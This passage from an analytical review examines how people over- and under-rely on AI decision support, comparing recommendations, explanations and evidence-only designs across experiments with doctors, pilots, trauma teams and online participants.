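| Final agreement with the AI | 90% | 90% |
| Relative AI reliance | 79% | 47% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 0% |
| Final score | 87 | 75 |

Both doctors agree with the AI on 90 scans, so a hospital that monitored only agreement could not tell that Doctor 1 gains 12 correct answers from the AI's help and Doctor 2 gains none.

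*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one more often when explanations contained examples than when they only listed important features. But people who saw examples were also worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more convincing whether or not it was right.

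*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern. Adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If advice is usually right, people can score better by following it more often, without getting better at recognising bad advice.

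The two-answer method asks people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which is the same cognitive forcing step as in the "update" design for the meal photographs. Twenty of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used some form of this method, so they may underestimate over-reliance on ordinary software, which usually shows its recommendation straight away. The method also leaves out cases in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer, although a doctor may become more confident in a mistake when the AI confirms it.

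### When people ignore good advice

Under-reliance gets less attention, but it can do as much harm. In each set of 12 questions in the meal experiment, the AI got 9 right and 3 wrong. People using the explanation designs missed the right ingredient on roughly 2.5 of the 9, and accepted the AI's wrong suggestion on about 1.9 of the 3. By this rough calculation, they gave more wrong answers by rejecting good suggestions than by accepting bad ones.

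Some people rarely look at advice they have to ask for. In a later experiment on choosing exercises, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) sometimes hid the AI's suggestion behind a button, as they report in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants high in need for cognition clicked the button 52 per cent of the time and those low in it 21 per cent, although the AI was right on three questions in four. A button meant to prevent over-reliance can therefore mean that the people least inclined to study a problem get no help with it.

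Low trust is another cause. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, but this willingness explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people an explanation that supports the AI's answer only when their trust is low. The extra persuasion might then correct a tendency to dismiss the AI, whereas it is harmful when someone already believes the AI too readily.

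### Changing the help to suit the person and the case

Software may be able to reduce over-reliance without giving up recommendations altogether. In their exercise experiments, Buçinca and colleagues tested software that changed the kind of help it gave from one question to the next. Participants read about a fictional person's health, goals and preferences, then decided which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. For each question, the software could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

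The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help in random combinations. The software used the results to estimate which kind worked best in each of 64 situations. Each situation combined the person's need for cognition, their score on three opening questions, the type of question, their record on that type, and whether the AI was right. This method is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns which action to choose from the results of past actions. The researchers designed one version to increase correct answers on the current question and another to increase correct answers later, without help. The second version had much less consistent results.

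Two experiments tested the software on new participants, 316 in the first and 964 in the second. In both, the version that aimed for immediate accuracy led to significantly more correct answers than always giving a recommendation and explanation. Each experiment also found complementarity, but in only one group, and the group differed between experiments. In the first, participants high in need for cognition were right 75 per cent of the time with adaptive help, compared with 59 per cent for people alone and 71 per cent for the AI. In the second, participants low in need for cognition were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the AI.

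Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, presents this work as a possible answer to over-reliance and says the software takes account of the AI's confidence. In the experiments, however, the software had better information, because the researchers told it whether the AI was right. Much of its success came from withholding help when the AI was wrong, which no real system can do reliably. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

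The meal experiment gives a rough idea of how good a real system's confidence estimates would need to be. Without the AI's suggestion, people did 41 points better on questions the AI got wrong (49 against 8 per cent) but about 32 points worse on questions it got right (roughly 40 against 72). Hiding the suggestion therefore improves results on average only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds 32/(32 + 41), or about 44 per cent. An AI that is right three times in four overall may have some cases that doubtful, but the software has to be able to identify them, which it can't do if its confidence is nearly the same on every question.

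Even so, the experiments show that the same recommendation can help in one case and do harm in another, so recommendations do not inevitably cause over-reliance. People can also over-rely on an AI that gives no recommendation. In the second experiment, participants low in need for cognition learned more when they always received an explanation without a recommendation than when they always received both, but they also over-relied more. They had to work out the AI's answer themselves, but the explanation gave only an advantage of the set the AI would have recommended, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals", and no advantage of the other set.

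## Weighing evidence with and without a recommendation

Miller proposes *evaluative AI* as an alternative to explanations that give only one option's advantages. The user suggests a possible answer, the software gives the evidence for and against it, and the user can then ask about another.

Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends, both with excellent judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and points out the strengths and weaknesses of your idea. In a survey at one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but people may choose differently when they have a real decision to make.

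### Miller's argument

Miller's argument starts from the claim that people faced with something unexplained, such as a patient's symptoms, think of possible causes, look for evidence that supports or undermines each, and settle on the one that fits best. Miller bases this partly on studies by Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to pick a few likely explanations and then check them one by one.

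But experts don't always do better by comparing more. Miller cites a study of stomach and bowel diagnoses in which intuition beat the systematic testing of hypotheses. In another study, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing people the evidence against their favoured option rather than laying out all the options evenly. A recommendation could also provide the initial conclusion, as long as the user then tries to refute it.

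Miller next argues that a recommendation changes what the decision-maker has to work out. Without one, a doctor examining a skin lesion compares possible diseases. Once the software suggests melanoma, the doctor also has to work out why it did so and whether to believe it. The software's explanation helps the doctor judge the software, but it gives a doctor who disagrees no reasons why a different diagnosis might be right.

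However, judging the software can be a sensible use of time. If the AI is right on 95 scans in 100 and the doctor on 75, looking for signs of AI mistakes may achieve more than diagnosing every scan from scratch. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis can also test the AI's against their own. Miller argues that cognitive forcing designs of this kind still act like Bluster, only pausing before giving one answer and defending it. That is a fair criticism of the explanations, but software could keep the recommendation and add evidence about the other options.

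From these claims Miller concludes that software should usually give evidence for and against each option and no verdict. The difficulty is that the evidence may contain a verdict anyway. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that predicts house prices using the *weight of evidence*. For a price band h and a feature x, this is:

weight = log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)]

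Suppose 60 per cent of expensive houses have a fireplace and 20 per cent of other houses do. The weight of a fireplace in favour of "expensive" is then the natural logarithm of 60/20, or about 1.1. A feature that is more common in other houses has a negative weight. If all price bands are equally common, the model predicts the band with the largest total weight. A user who adds up the bars on the screen therefore arrives at the same recommendation that the software left out.

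Users can still disagree by giving some features less weight. As Le and colleagues point out, a doctor should ignore dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, however much weight the model gives it. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, want users to be able to challenge the evidence, its weights and the result, but they also propose that the software rank the options. In their medical example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at a strength of 0.40, ahead of a drug to open the airways at 0.31. They regard the ranking as the software's preference, not a final decision, but a user in a hurry may not see the difference. A ranked list is also much closer to Bluster than the original proposal was.

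Miller does not extend the argument to decisions made at scale, for which recommendations may be best. Miller also compares five kinds of decision support and finds that none of them, including evaluative AI, helps users determine how much each outcome matters to the people affected. Evidence for and against melanoma helps determine whether a patient has it, but not how much surgery the patient would accept to be safe.

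### Measuring the evidence threshold

Two people can be right equally often and make opposite mistakes. *Signal detection theory* describes the difference with two numbers. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone tells cases where the answer is yes from cases where it is no. The criterion, or c, is the person's evidence threshold, and a higher c means that the person needs more evidence before saying yes. The formulas are:

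d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of true cases in which the person says yes, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of false cases in which they say yes. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose three analysts each look at 200 pairs of photographs and say whether both show the same person. Half the pairs are true matches.

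| Analyst | H | F | d′ | c | Missed matches | False matches | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 16 | 67% |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 31 | 31 | 69% |
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 16 | 50 | 67% |

For the strict analyst, d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1 and c is −0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5. The strict and lenient analysts are equally accurate, so a police force that checked only accuracy would not notice that the lenient one wrongly identifies 50 people and the strict one 16.

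### The word-puzzle experiment

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare recommendations with evidence alone. They showed 290 UK participants sets of 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Participants who said yes also had to pick out the words that belonged to the theme. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were right 70 per cent of the time. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

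One group had no AI. Of the other four, one saw only a recommendation, one saw a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, one saw a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, and one was given evidence to explore without a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. The table shows how far each design moved the evidence threshold from that of the group without AI. The ranges are based on the standard error of 0.06 that Benk and Miller report for each estimate.

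| Design | Change in threshold | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | −0.31 to −0.07 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | −0.46 to −0.22 |
| Recommendation with exploration | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 |
| Evidence alone | −0.09 | −0.21 to +0.03 |

All three designs with a recommendation made people significantly more inclined to say yes, while evidence alone did not. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias", while evidence alone leaves people's own standards in place. They recommend judging software by whether it keeps those standards stable, especially when people have to oversee an AI.

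The results support part of this conclusion. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not show that the two groups differ. If the groups were of similar size, the gap between any two of them also has a standard error of about 0.06, so it has to reach roughly 0.12 to be significant. Evidence alone differs from a plain recommendation by only 0.10, which could be due to chance, and from a recommendation with an explanation by 0.25, which is clearly significant. It differs from a recommendation with exploration by 0.12, which is borderline.

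Adding exploration to a recommendation did not undo its effect. The threshold fell by 0.21 with exploration and 0.19 without. This suggests that adding a panel of alternatives may not protect judgement if the recommendation stays. The explanation appears to have made the shift larger, which fits the finding that written rationales made people follow an AI more often on questions of personal judgement.

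It is less clear that a lower threshold was worse. The baseline threshold without AI was 1.16, well above the strict analyst's 0.5. If d′ is 1 and half the puzzles contain the theme, a person with threshold c says yes once the theme's probability passes 1/(1 + e^−c). At 1.16 that probability is 76 per cent, and the person finds only about a quarter of the real themes. A recommendation with an explanation lowered c to 0.82, and so the required probability to 69 per cent. The best cut-off is 50 per cent when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so on these assumptions everyone was too strict and recommendations brought people closer to the best cut-off. Accuracy would rise from about 60 to 64 per cent, a gain small enough that it could have gone undetected in the experiment.

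By contrast, an analyst who considers a false identification nine times as bad as a missed one should say yes only when more than 90 per cent sure. If the analyst's threshold is 76 per cent, a recommendation that lowers it makes the analyst's decisions worse. A false yes in a word puzzle harms nobody, so the experiment can show that thresholds moved but not that people decided worse.

A shift in the threshold can be a problem for judgement even when it improves accuracy. The threshold depends on values, so software that changes it without the person noticing has changed a value judgement. However, the strict baseline may not have reflected anyone's values, since some participants may have said no only because they could not find the words that made up the theme.

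People who saw a plain recommendation, or one with an explanation, lowered their thresholds significantly between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, but the control group and the group with evidence alone did not. Feedback on the first ten puzzles can't fully explain the drop, since the control group received it too. Sensitivity improved in every group, and most with evidence alone, which suggests that working through the evidence may have helped people learn the task.

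Benk and Miller also say that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but their thresholds did not differ. But their participants were members of the public. A study would need to compare the size of the shift in experts and novices, not just their average thresholds, to find out whether expertise protects people.

People took longest to decide when they saw only the evidence, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. Over 100 decisions, that adds about 33 minutes with no measurable gain in accuracy. An organisation might accept the extra time for identifying suspects but probably not for sorting email.

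### How often the AI is wrong

Other experiments have compared evidence with recommendations directly. Their results differ, but evidence tends to do better when the AI is wrong more often.

| Experiment | AI wrong | Evidence without a verdict, compared with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 50% | Better probability estimates, less over-reliance |
| News, weaker AI | 35% | Less over-reliance, no significant difference in accuracy |
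| Word puzzles | 30% | No significant difference in accuracy |
| Incomes | 25% | No significant difference in accuracy |
| News, stronger AI | 10% | Less accurate |

Evaluative AI had its best result in the house-price experiment. Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. People who saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it accepted 74 per cent of its wrong predictions. People who saw evidence for and against all three price bands, without the prediction, chose the same wrong answer as the model 53 per cent of the time. When the model was right, they disagreed with it 24 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who saw the prediction. Both groups took about 18 minutes for the whole task.

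A third group saw the evidence behind the model's prediction but not which price band it referred to. When the model was correct, these participants chose a different answer 41 per cent of the time, and many ignored evidence they could not interpret. People therefore needed to see how the evidence applied to each option, and hiding the prediction was not enough on its own.

The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which favours any design that weakens its influence. Their figures give a rough idea of what would happen with a better model. Showing evidence alone kept people from repeating the model's mistake in about 20.6 of every 100 cases where it was wrong, but lost 6.6 right answers in every 100 cases where it was correct. If everyone who avoids the model's mistake finds the right price, evidence alone produces more correct answers only when the model is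 wrong more than 6.6/(6.6 + 20.6), or about 24 per cent, of the time. Some people will avoid one wrong price and choose another, so the real threshold is probably higher.

Evidence can also mislead people when there is no recommendation. In a smaller follow-up, participants explained their choices, and those with evidence for every price band used it more than the other groups. They often noticed when two bands had similar support. But when all the evidence for one expensive house favoured "medium", everyone chose that band.

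Ma, Zhang and colleagues' (2024) comparison in *Beyond Recommender* is especially useful because they varied the AI's accuracy within a single task. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people working alone got right about 80 per cent of the time. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's help, then gave a final answer. One version of the AI recommended a category. Another highlighted words for and against each category and marked the two most likely categories. A third always argued against the participant's choice.

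When the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, its recommendation led to significantly better final answers than weighing the evidence or arguing against the participant. When it was right 65 per cent of the time, both alternatives reduced over-reliance. The evidence version had the highest accuracy, but its advantage over the recommendation could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues conclude that no single role suits every AI. For questions of fact, their results suggest the case for withholding a recommendation gets weaker as AI improves.

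The income experiment came closest to Miller's idea of letting users decide what evidence to see. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median. They had 20 facts about each stranger, such as age and education, and could earn up to £6 extra for good estimates. The Brier score below is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the stranger earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

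| Help given | Brier score | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence shown | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score could be due to chance, which is unsurprising when each person made only four estimates. People who saw evidence spent significantly longer on the task without a clear benefit, although they did not report more mental effort.

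Of the 91 people who could ask for evidence, 57 opened the evidence for both sides every time. The rest skipped at least some of it, as Miller had feared users might. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three facts on average, compared with two for those given a recommendation and 1.6 for those who could ask for evidence. Kornowicz suggests that people had handed some of the thinking to the AI, even when it gave no recommendation. They may also have found it easier to mention the AI's summary than to list the facts in it.

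### Feedback on a person's own reasoning

People can also work out an answer before using AI to test it. A Norwegian hospital tried this with software that estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed the developers for 18 months, while three clinicians tried the software on nine infants (*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, 2026). The clinicians saw its estimate only after deciding on further care.

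The first version showed only a percentage for the estimated risk. For the second infant it showed 1 per cent, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had detected. The developers had expected to explain the model's inner workings, but after watching the clinicians replay a video to settle a disagreement, they instead added a graph of the estimated risk for every five seconds, so that clinicians could go back to the moments the model rated as suspicious.

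The real disagreement was over the eighth infant, whose risk the clinicians had judged to be low and the software put at 76 per cent. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" one clinician said. She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

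Sporsem and colleagues see this as an example of evaluative AI, although the software did give a verdict. The verdict prompted the clinicians to look at the evidence again and did not replace their own assessment. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether their decisions improved.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly compared AI feedback with AI recommendations on a task with no single right answer. In the study, 21 people, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio from 31 funds. They were investing for a cautious 40-year-old, so the study did not test whether people chose in line with their own values. Each participant used two versions of the AI tool, in random order. In one, they pressed a button and GPT-4o recommended funds to buy or sell. In the other, they wrote down their plan and their reasons, and GPT-4o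 commented on matters such as risk and overlap between funds.

| | Feedback on own plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the returns | 67% | 43% |
| Said the AI gave new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Preferred this version | 10 people | 11 people |

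Feedback took about twice as long as recommendations, largely because participants spent more than eight minutes writing their plans. The portfolios improved slightly more across countries with feedback and across industries with recommendations. These differences were small compared with the variation between people, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

The drop from 86 per cent confident to 43 per cent satisfied may mean people had trusted the recommendations too much. Reicherts and colleagues also suggest that participants felt less ownership of those decisions and blamed the AI when returns were poor. The returns were invented, so satisfaction with them does not measure who invested better.

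In interviews, some participants said that feedback left them freer to think, and one admitted following the recommendations without much thought. Another thought the recommendations had probably prompted more reflection, and a third, who wanted to check every point, found them more work. Feedback helped most when people had not yet made up their minds. Those who arrived with a finished plan often took the comments as confirmation or dismissed them, and one admitted looking for sentences that supported the plan.

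## Pilots and trauma teams deciding in emergencies

A pilot with a failed engine or a doctor with a bleeding patient usually can't take the time to write out a plan, as an investor can. In two experiments, professionals in such situations made decisions with recommendations, with organised information, or with neither. In the first, airline pilots who saw recommendations were more likely to overlook a serious problem with an airport. In the second, trauma staff made more correct decisions when they had both information and recommendations.

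### Diverting an airliner

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied *diversions*, in which pilots who can't reach their destination have to choose another airport. Each of 32 professional pilots sat alone at a flight simulator, next to a tablet that listed the surrounding airports in a table. The columns showed runway and weather conditions, flying time and the fuel left on arrival, and pilots could sort the table by any of them. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

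| Version | During normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Not available | The table, with no AI |
| Recommendations | Not available | Airports ranked, up to three recommended, possible problems in yellow or red |
| Hints | The table, with possible problems in yellow or red | The same, adjusted to the type of emergency |
| Both | As for hints | As for recommendations |

The "AI" was a formula that the researchers tuned by hand. It gave each airport a weighted sum of scores, much like the formula for choosing among the four clinic sites. The plain table was meant only as a baseline, but it is the version closest to trade-off exploration because it listed the options without ranking them or marking any as doubtful.

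Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to encourage *backward reasoning*, in which a person starts from a proposed answer and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. In *forward reasoning*, the person starts from the situation and works towards an answer. Suppose Hamburg airport closes and the system recommends Hanover. A pilot reasoning backward checks Hanover's runway, weather and distance, and finds them acceptable. A pilot reasoning forward might first ask where the other flights to Hamburg will go. The researchers designed the hints to encourage forward reasoning by keeping pilots familiar with nearby airports before anything went wrong.

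Each pilot worked through three scenarios while thinking aloud. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca, although four pilots in an earlier focus group had preferred Faro in Portugal or returning to Tenerife. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight with the plain table. Almost every pilot made the same choice in each of these two scenarios, so the recommendations could hardly have improved or worsened it.

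In the third scenario, Hamburg closed about an hour before landing. Hanover is the usual alternative and has good ground links to Hamburg, but in the real closure that inspired the scenario, diverted flights had filled it up. The system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told pilots that it used only the information in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. If a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of room. They counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

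| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Risk relative to the plain table (95% confidence interval) | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | n/a | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39.18) | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28.40) | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23.07) | 5 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant (p = 0.02 on a one-sided test). Its confidence interval runs from slightly less risk to 39 times as much, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

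The last column weakens the case for the plain table. Two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover with it did so because Berlin was closer, without having noticed the traffic problem. Five pilots with the plain table cited traffic, compared with two who had recommendations, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16 on the same kind of test). Pilots who had both hints and recommendations cited traffic as often as those with the plain table.

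Zhang and Reicherts (2025) later wrote, in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, that the hints had led to less over-reliance than recommendations. The numbers, six of eight against four of eight, don't establish this. Even if the two versions were equally likely to mislead pilots, a gap at least this large in favour of the hints would appear about three times in ten (one-sided Fisher test, p ≈ 0.30).

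The hints may even have misled pilots. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, which pilots with the plain table dismissed in a few words or didn't mention. The other three versions marked the wet runways in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they thought the runways were safe. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," said one pilot who had only hints and considered Hanover partly for that reason. The recommendation version had the same red marks, so the study can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the colours.

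Thinking independently seemed to help. Three pilots in the recommendation group set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options, and two of those three were the only pilots in the group to think of traffic.

### Preparing and negotiating

Some pilots edited the criteria behind the system's recommendations when they disagreed with a preset criterion or when the system had not recommended the airport they favoured. In the second case, they removed or relaxed criteria they considered unimportant to see whether the system would then recommend their airport. When it did, they took the new recommendation as confirmation of their choice.

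Editing the criteria gives pilots some control over the priorities built into a recommendation. But if a pilot adjusts the criteria until the system recommends the airport they already preferred, that recommendation is weak evidence that the airport is the best choice. Adjusting the criteria can be more informative when the system still recommends something else. One pilot could not get the system to recommend his preferred airport, and this made him think further about his decision.

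The versions also affected speed, mainly after the engine failure. Compared with pilots with the plain table, those with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average (95% confidence interval −4 to 174), those with hints 99 seconds sooner (10 to 188), and those with both 119 seconds sooner (30 to 208). The three AI versions did not differ significantly. After the heart attack, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but the interval (−6 to 170) includes zero. The paper reports this result as significant only by a looser standard than usual. In the airport closure, where nobody had to hurry, decision times were similar.

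These times start when the pilot called up the system or switched it to emergency mode, so they leave out any earlier preparation. That is reasonable, since pilots can prepare in quiet moments, when they are less pressed for time. Many pilots with both kinds of help had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation then confirmed their plan, while pilots who had only the recommendation still had to check it.

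Preparation was less useful in the other two scenarios. Pilots needed several minutes to secure the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had flown on and they had to reassess their situation. On the way to Hamburg, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but the closure required a convenient airport near the destination.

Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. But 30 of the 32 said the system's main benefit was a quick overview of information they normally have to gather from several places, and even the plain table provided that.

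### Treating injured children

Trauma teams must decide within minutes whether an injured child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support for these two decisions with 35 surgeons, physicians and other trained staff from six American hospital systems.

Each participant watched 12 simulated cases based on real patients, all borderline for one of the two treatments. A recorded voice described the accident, the child's vital signs and the examination findings. The recording lasted about 90 seconds on average, and participants could answer at any point during it or in the 30 seconds after it. They had no AI support for three cases. For another three, a display collected the information as it came in and marked abnormal findings. For the remaining six, the same display also showed risk estimates and recommendations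 at the end of the recording. The researchers simulated the AI and made nine of every 12 recommendations correct.

The table shows how often final answers were correct, according to when participants chose them.

| Support | Chosen during the recording | Chosen after the recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Information with recommendations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.80 compared with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone multiplied them by 1.26, which could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). Adding recommendations to the information multiplied the odds by a further 1.44, which could also be due to chance (0.96 to 2.14). The experiment therefore shows that information and recommendations together improved decisions, but not that the recommendations contributed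 to the improvement. Neither kind of support made participants significantly slower or faster.

The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. By the paper's counts, participants chose about 80 per cent of their final answers in the recommendation cases before a recommendation appeared. In a third of the decisions, they moved on to the next case without seeing it. Yet the answers they chose during the recording were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for information alone, although the two displays were the same until the recommendation appeared.

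Part of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted the answers. When a recommendation prompted someone to correct a mistake, the corrected answer counted as chosen after the recording, which removed a wrong answer from the earlier group. But that happened in only 16 of 408 decisions, too few to explain the whole gap, so some of the package's apparent benefit may be chance.

Wrong recommendations did little harm. Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and gave the wrong answer in 34 of them, but in 26 of those 34 they had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. They saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions and were right in 132. Across all 408 decisions, including those in which participants never saw the recommendation, whether it was correct had no significant effect on their accuracy.

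Participants rarely changed their minds in either direction. The counts give rough versions of the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed:

- When participants had already answered wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched to it in 15 of 66 decisions, a relative AI reliance of 23 per cent.
- When they had already answered correctly and then saw a wrong recommendation, they kept their own answer in 29 of 31, a relative self-reliance of 94 per cent.

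Under-reliance was thus the bigger problem for people who had already made up their minds. Twelve of the 35 participants said they ignored the recommendations, and 18 said they considered them. An emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. A surgeon called the same experience "discomfiting".

That surgeon also objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data" and asked whose recommendations the AI had learned from. The objection applies to the scoring too. For transfusions, the correct answer was what two physicians agreed on after reviewing the patient's chart. For brain surgery, it was what had happened to the real patient. In a borderline case, a participant more willing to operate than the original team could be marked wrong without having misread the evidence.

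### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the airport closure, the pilots received a bad recommendation, so following it could only hurt them. The trauma staff received recommendations that were right three times in four, so following them could also help. To judge the pilots' system as a whole, an airline would need to know how often the system misses something as important as traffic and how often it finds a good airport that pilots would have missed, and it can't learn either from the three scenarios.

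The systems also differed in what they left out. The trauma display collected findings that participants were hearing anyway, but the tablet didn't show traffic at Hanover, so pilots had to think of it themselves. Removing the recommendations doesn't solve this problem, because the plain table also left out traffic. A surgical resident in the trauma study worried that the display might draw attention away from information it lacked. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that such displays should also list what the team doesn't yet know, so that people can decide whether to wait for it.

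The timing of the recommendation also differed. Pilots in the recommendation group saw one as they began to choose an airport, while most of the trauma staff had already answered before they saw one. The late recommendation worked much like the cognitive forcing designs that ask people to decide first.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this difference with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and the other saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. They also found the AI less useful. Diagnosing first took no longer overall, but it wasn't a clear improvement, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists and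 those who diagnosed first didn't follow some of its correct advice.

Time pressure can strengthen what psychologists call *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first answer and not move far enough away from it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 online participants predicted whether students would pass a course after seeing an AI's prediction. They had between 10 and 25 seconds for each student, and the researchers reversed some correct predictions to see whether participants would notice. According to a summary by Mastrianni and colleagues, participants were more likely to move away from a wrong prediction when they had more time.

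They contrast this with an experiment by Cao, Gomez and Huang, in which participants answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to accept it. Both results make sense if hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have, whether it came from the AI or from themselves. This could explain why so few of the trauma staff switched to a correct recommendation in the last 30 seconds. But it can't explain why pilots chose Hanover, since the airport closure was the only scenario where they had plenty of time.

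### Speed against over-reliance

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues varied time pressure and the order of the advice. In their main experiment, 316 online participants spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by following written rules. The best medicine earned one point and a workable but inferior one earned half a point. The AI averaged 0.70 points. Half the participants saw countdown timers, including one that recommended spending no more than a minute on each alien. Over-reliance here also includes following the AI's recommendation of an inferior medicine.

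| | Average score | Seconds per patient | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timers** | | | |
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | n/a |
| AI's answer first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| **Timers** | | | |
| No AI | 0.51 | 44 | n/a |
| AI's answer first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, it made no significant difference whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. With timers, people who saw the AI's answer first over-relied on it significantly more, but they were 14 seconds faster per patient and their average score per patient was about the same. At these speeds, someone who sees the AI's answer first treats about 29 patients in 20 minutes and earns roughly 22 points, compared with about 22 patients and 17 points for someone who answers first. More over-reliance may be acceptable if patients are waiting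 and mistakes are minor, but the extra 14 seconds may well be worthwhile if a single mistake could be fatal.

The best order may also depend on the person and the case. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, having to answer first raised scores on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55 to 70 per cent among the half of participants who over-relied most. The other half scored about the same either way. This analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs to be tested separately.

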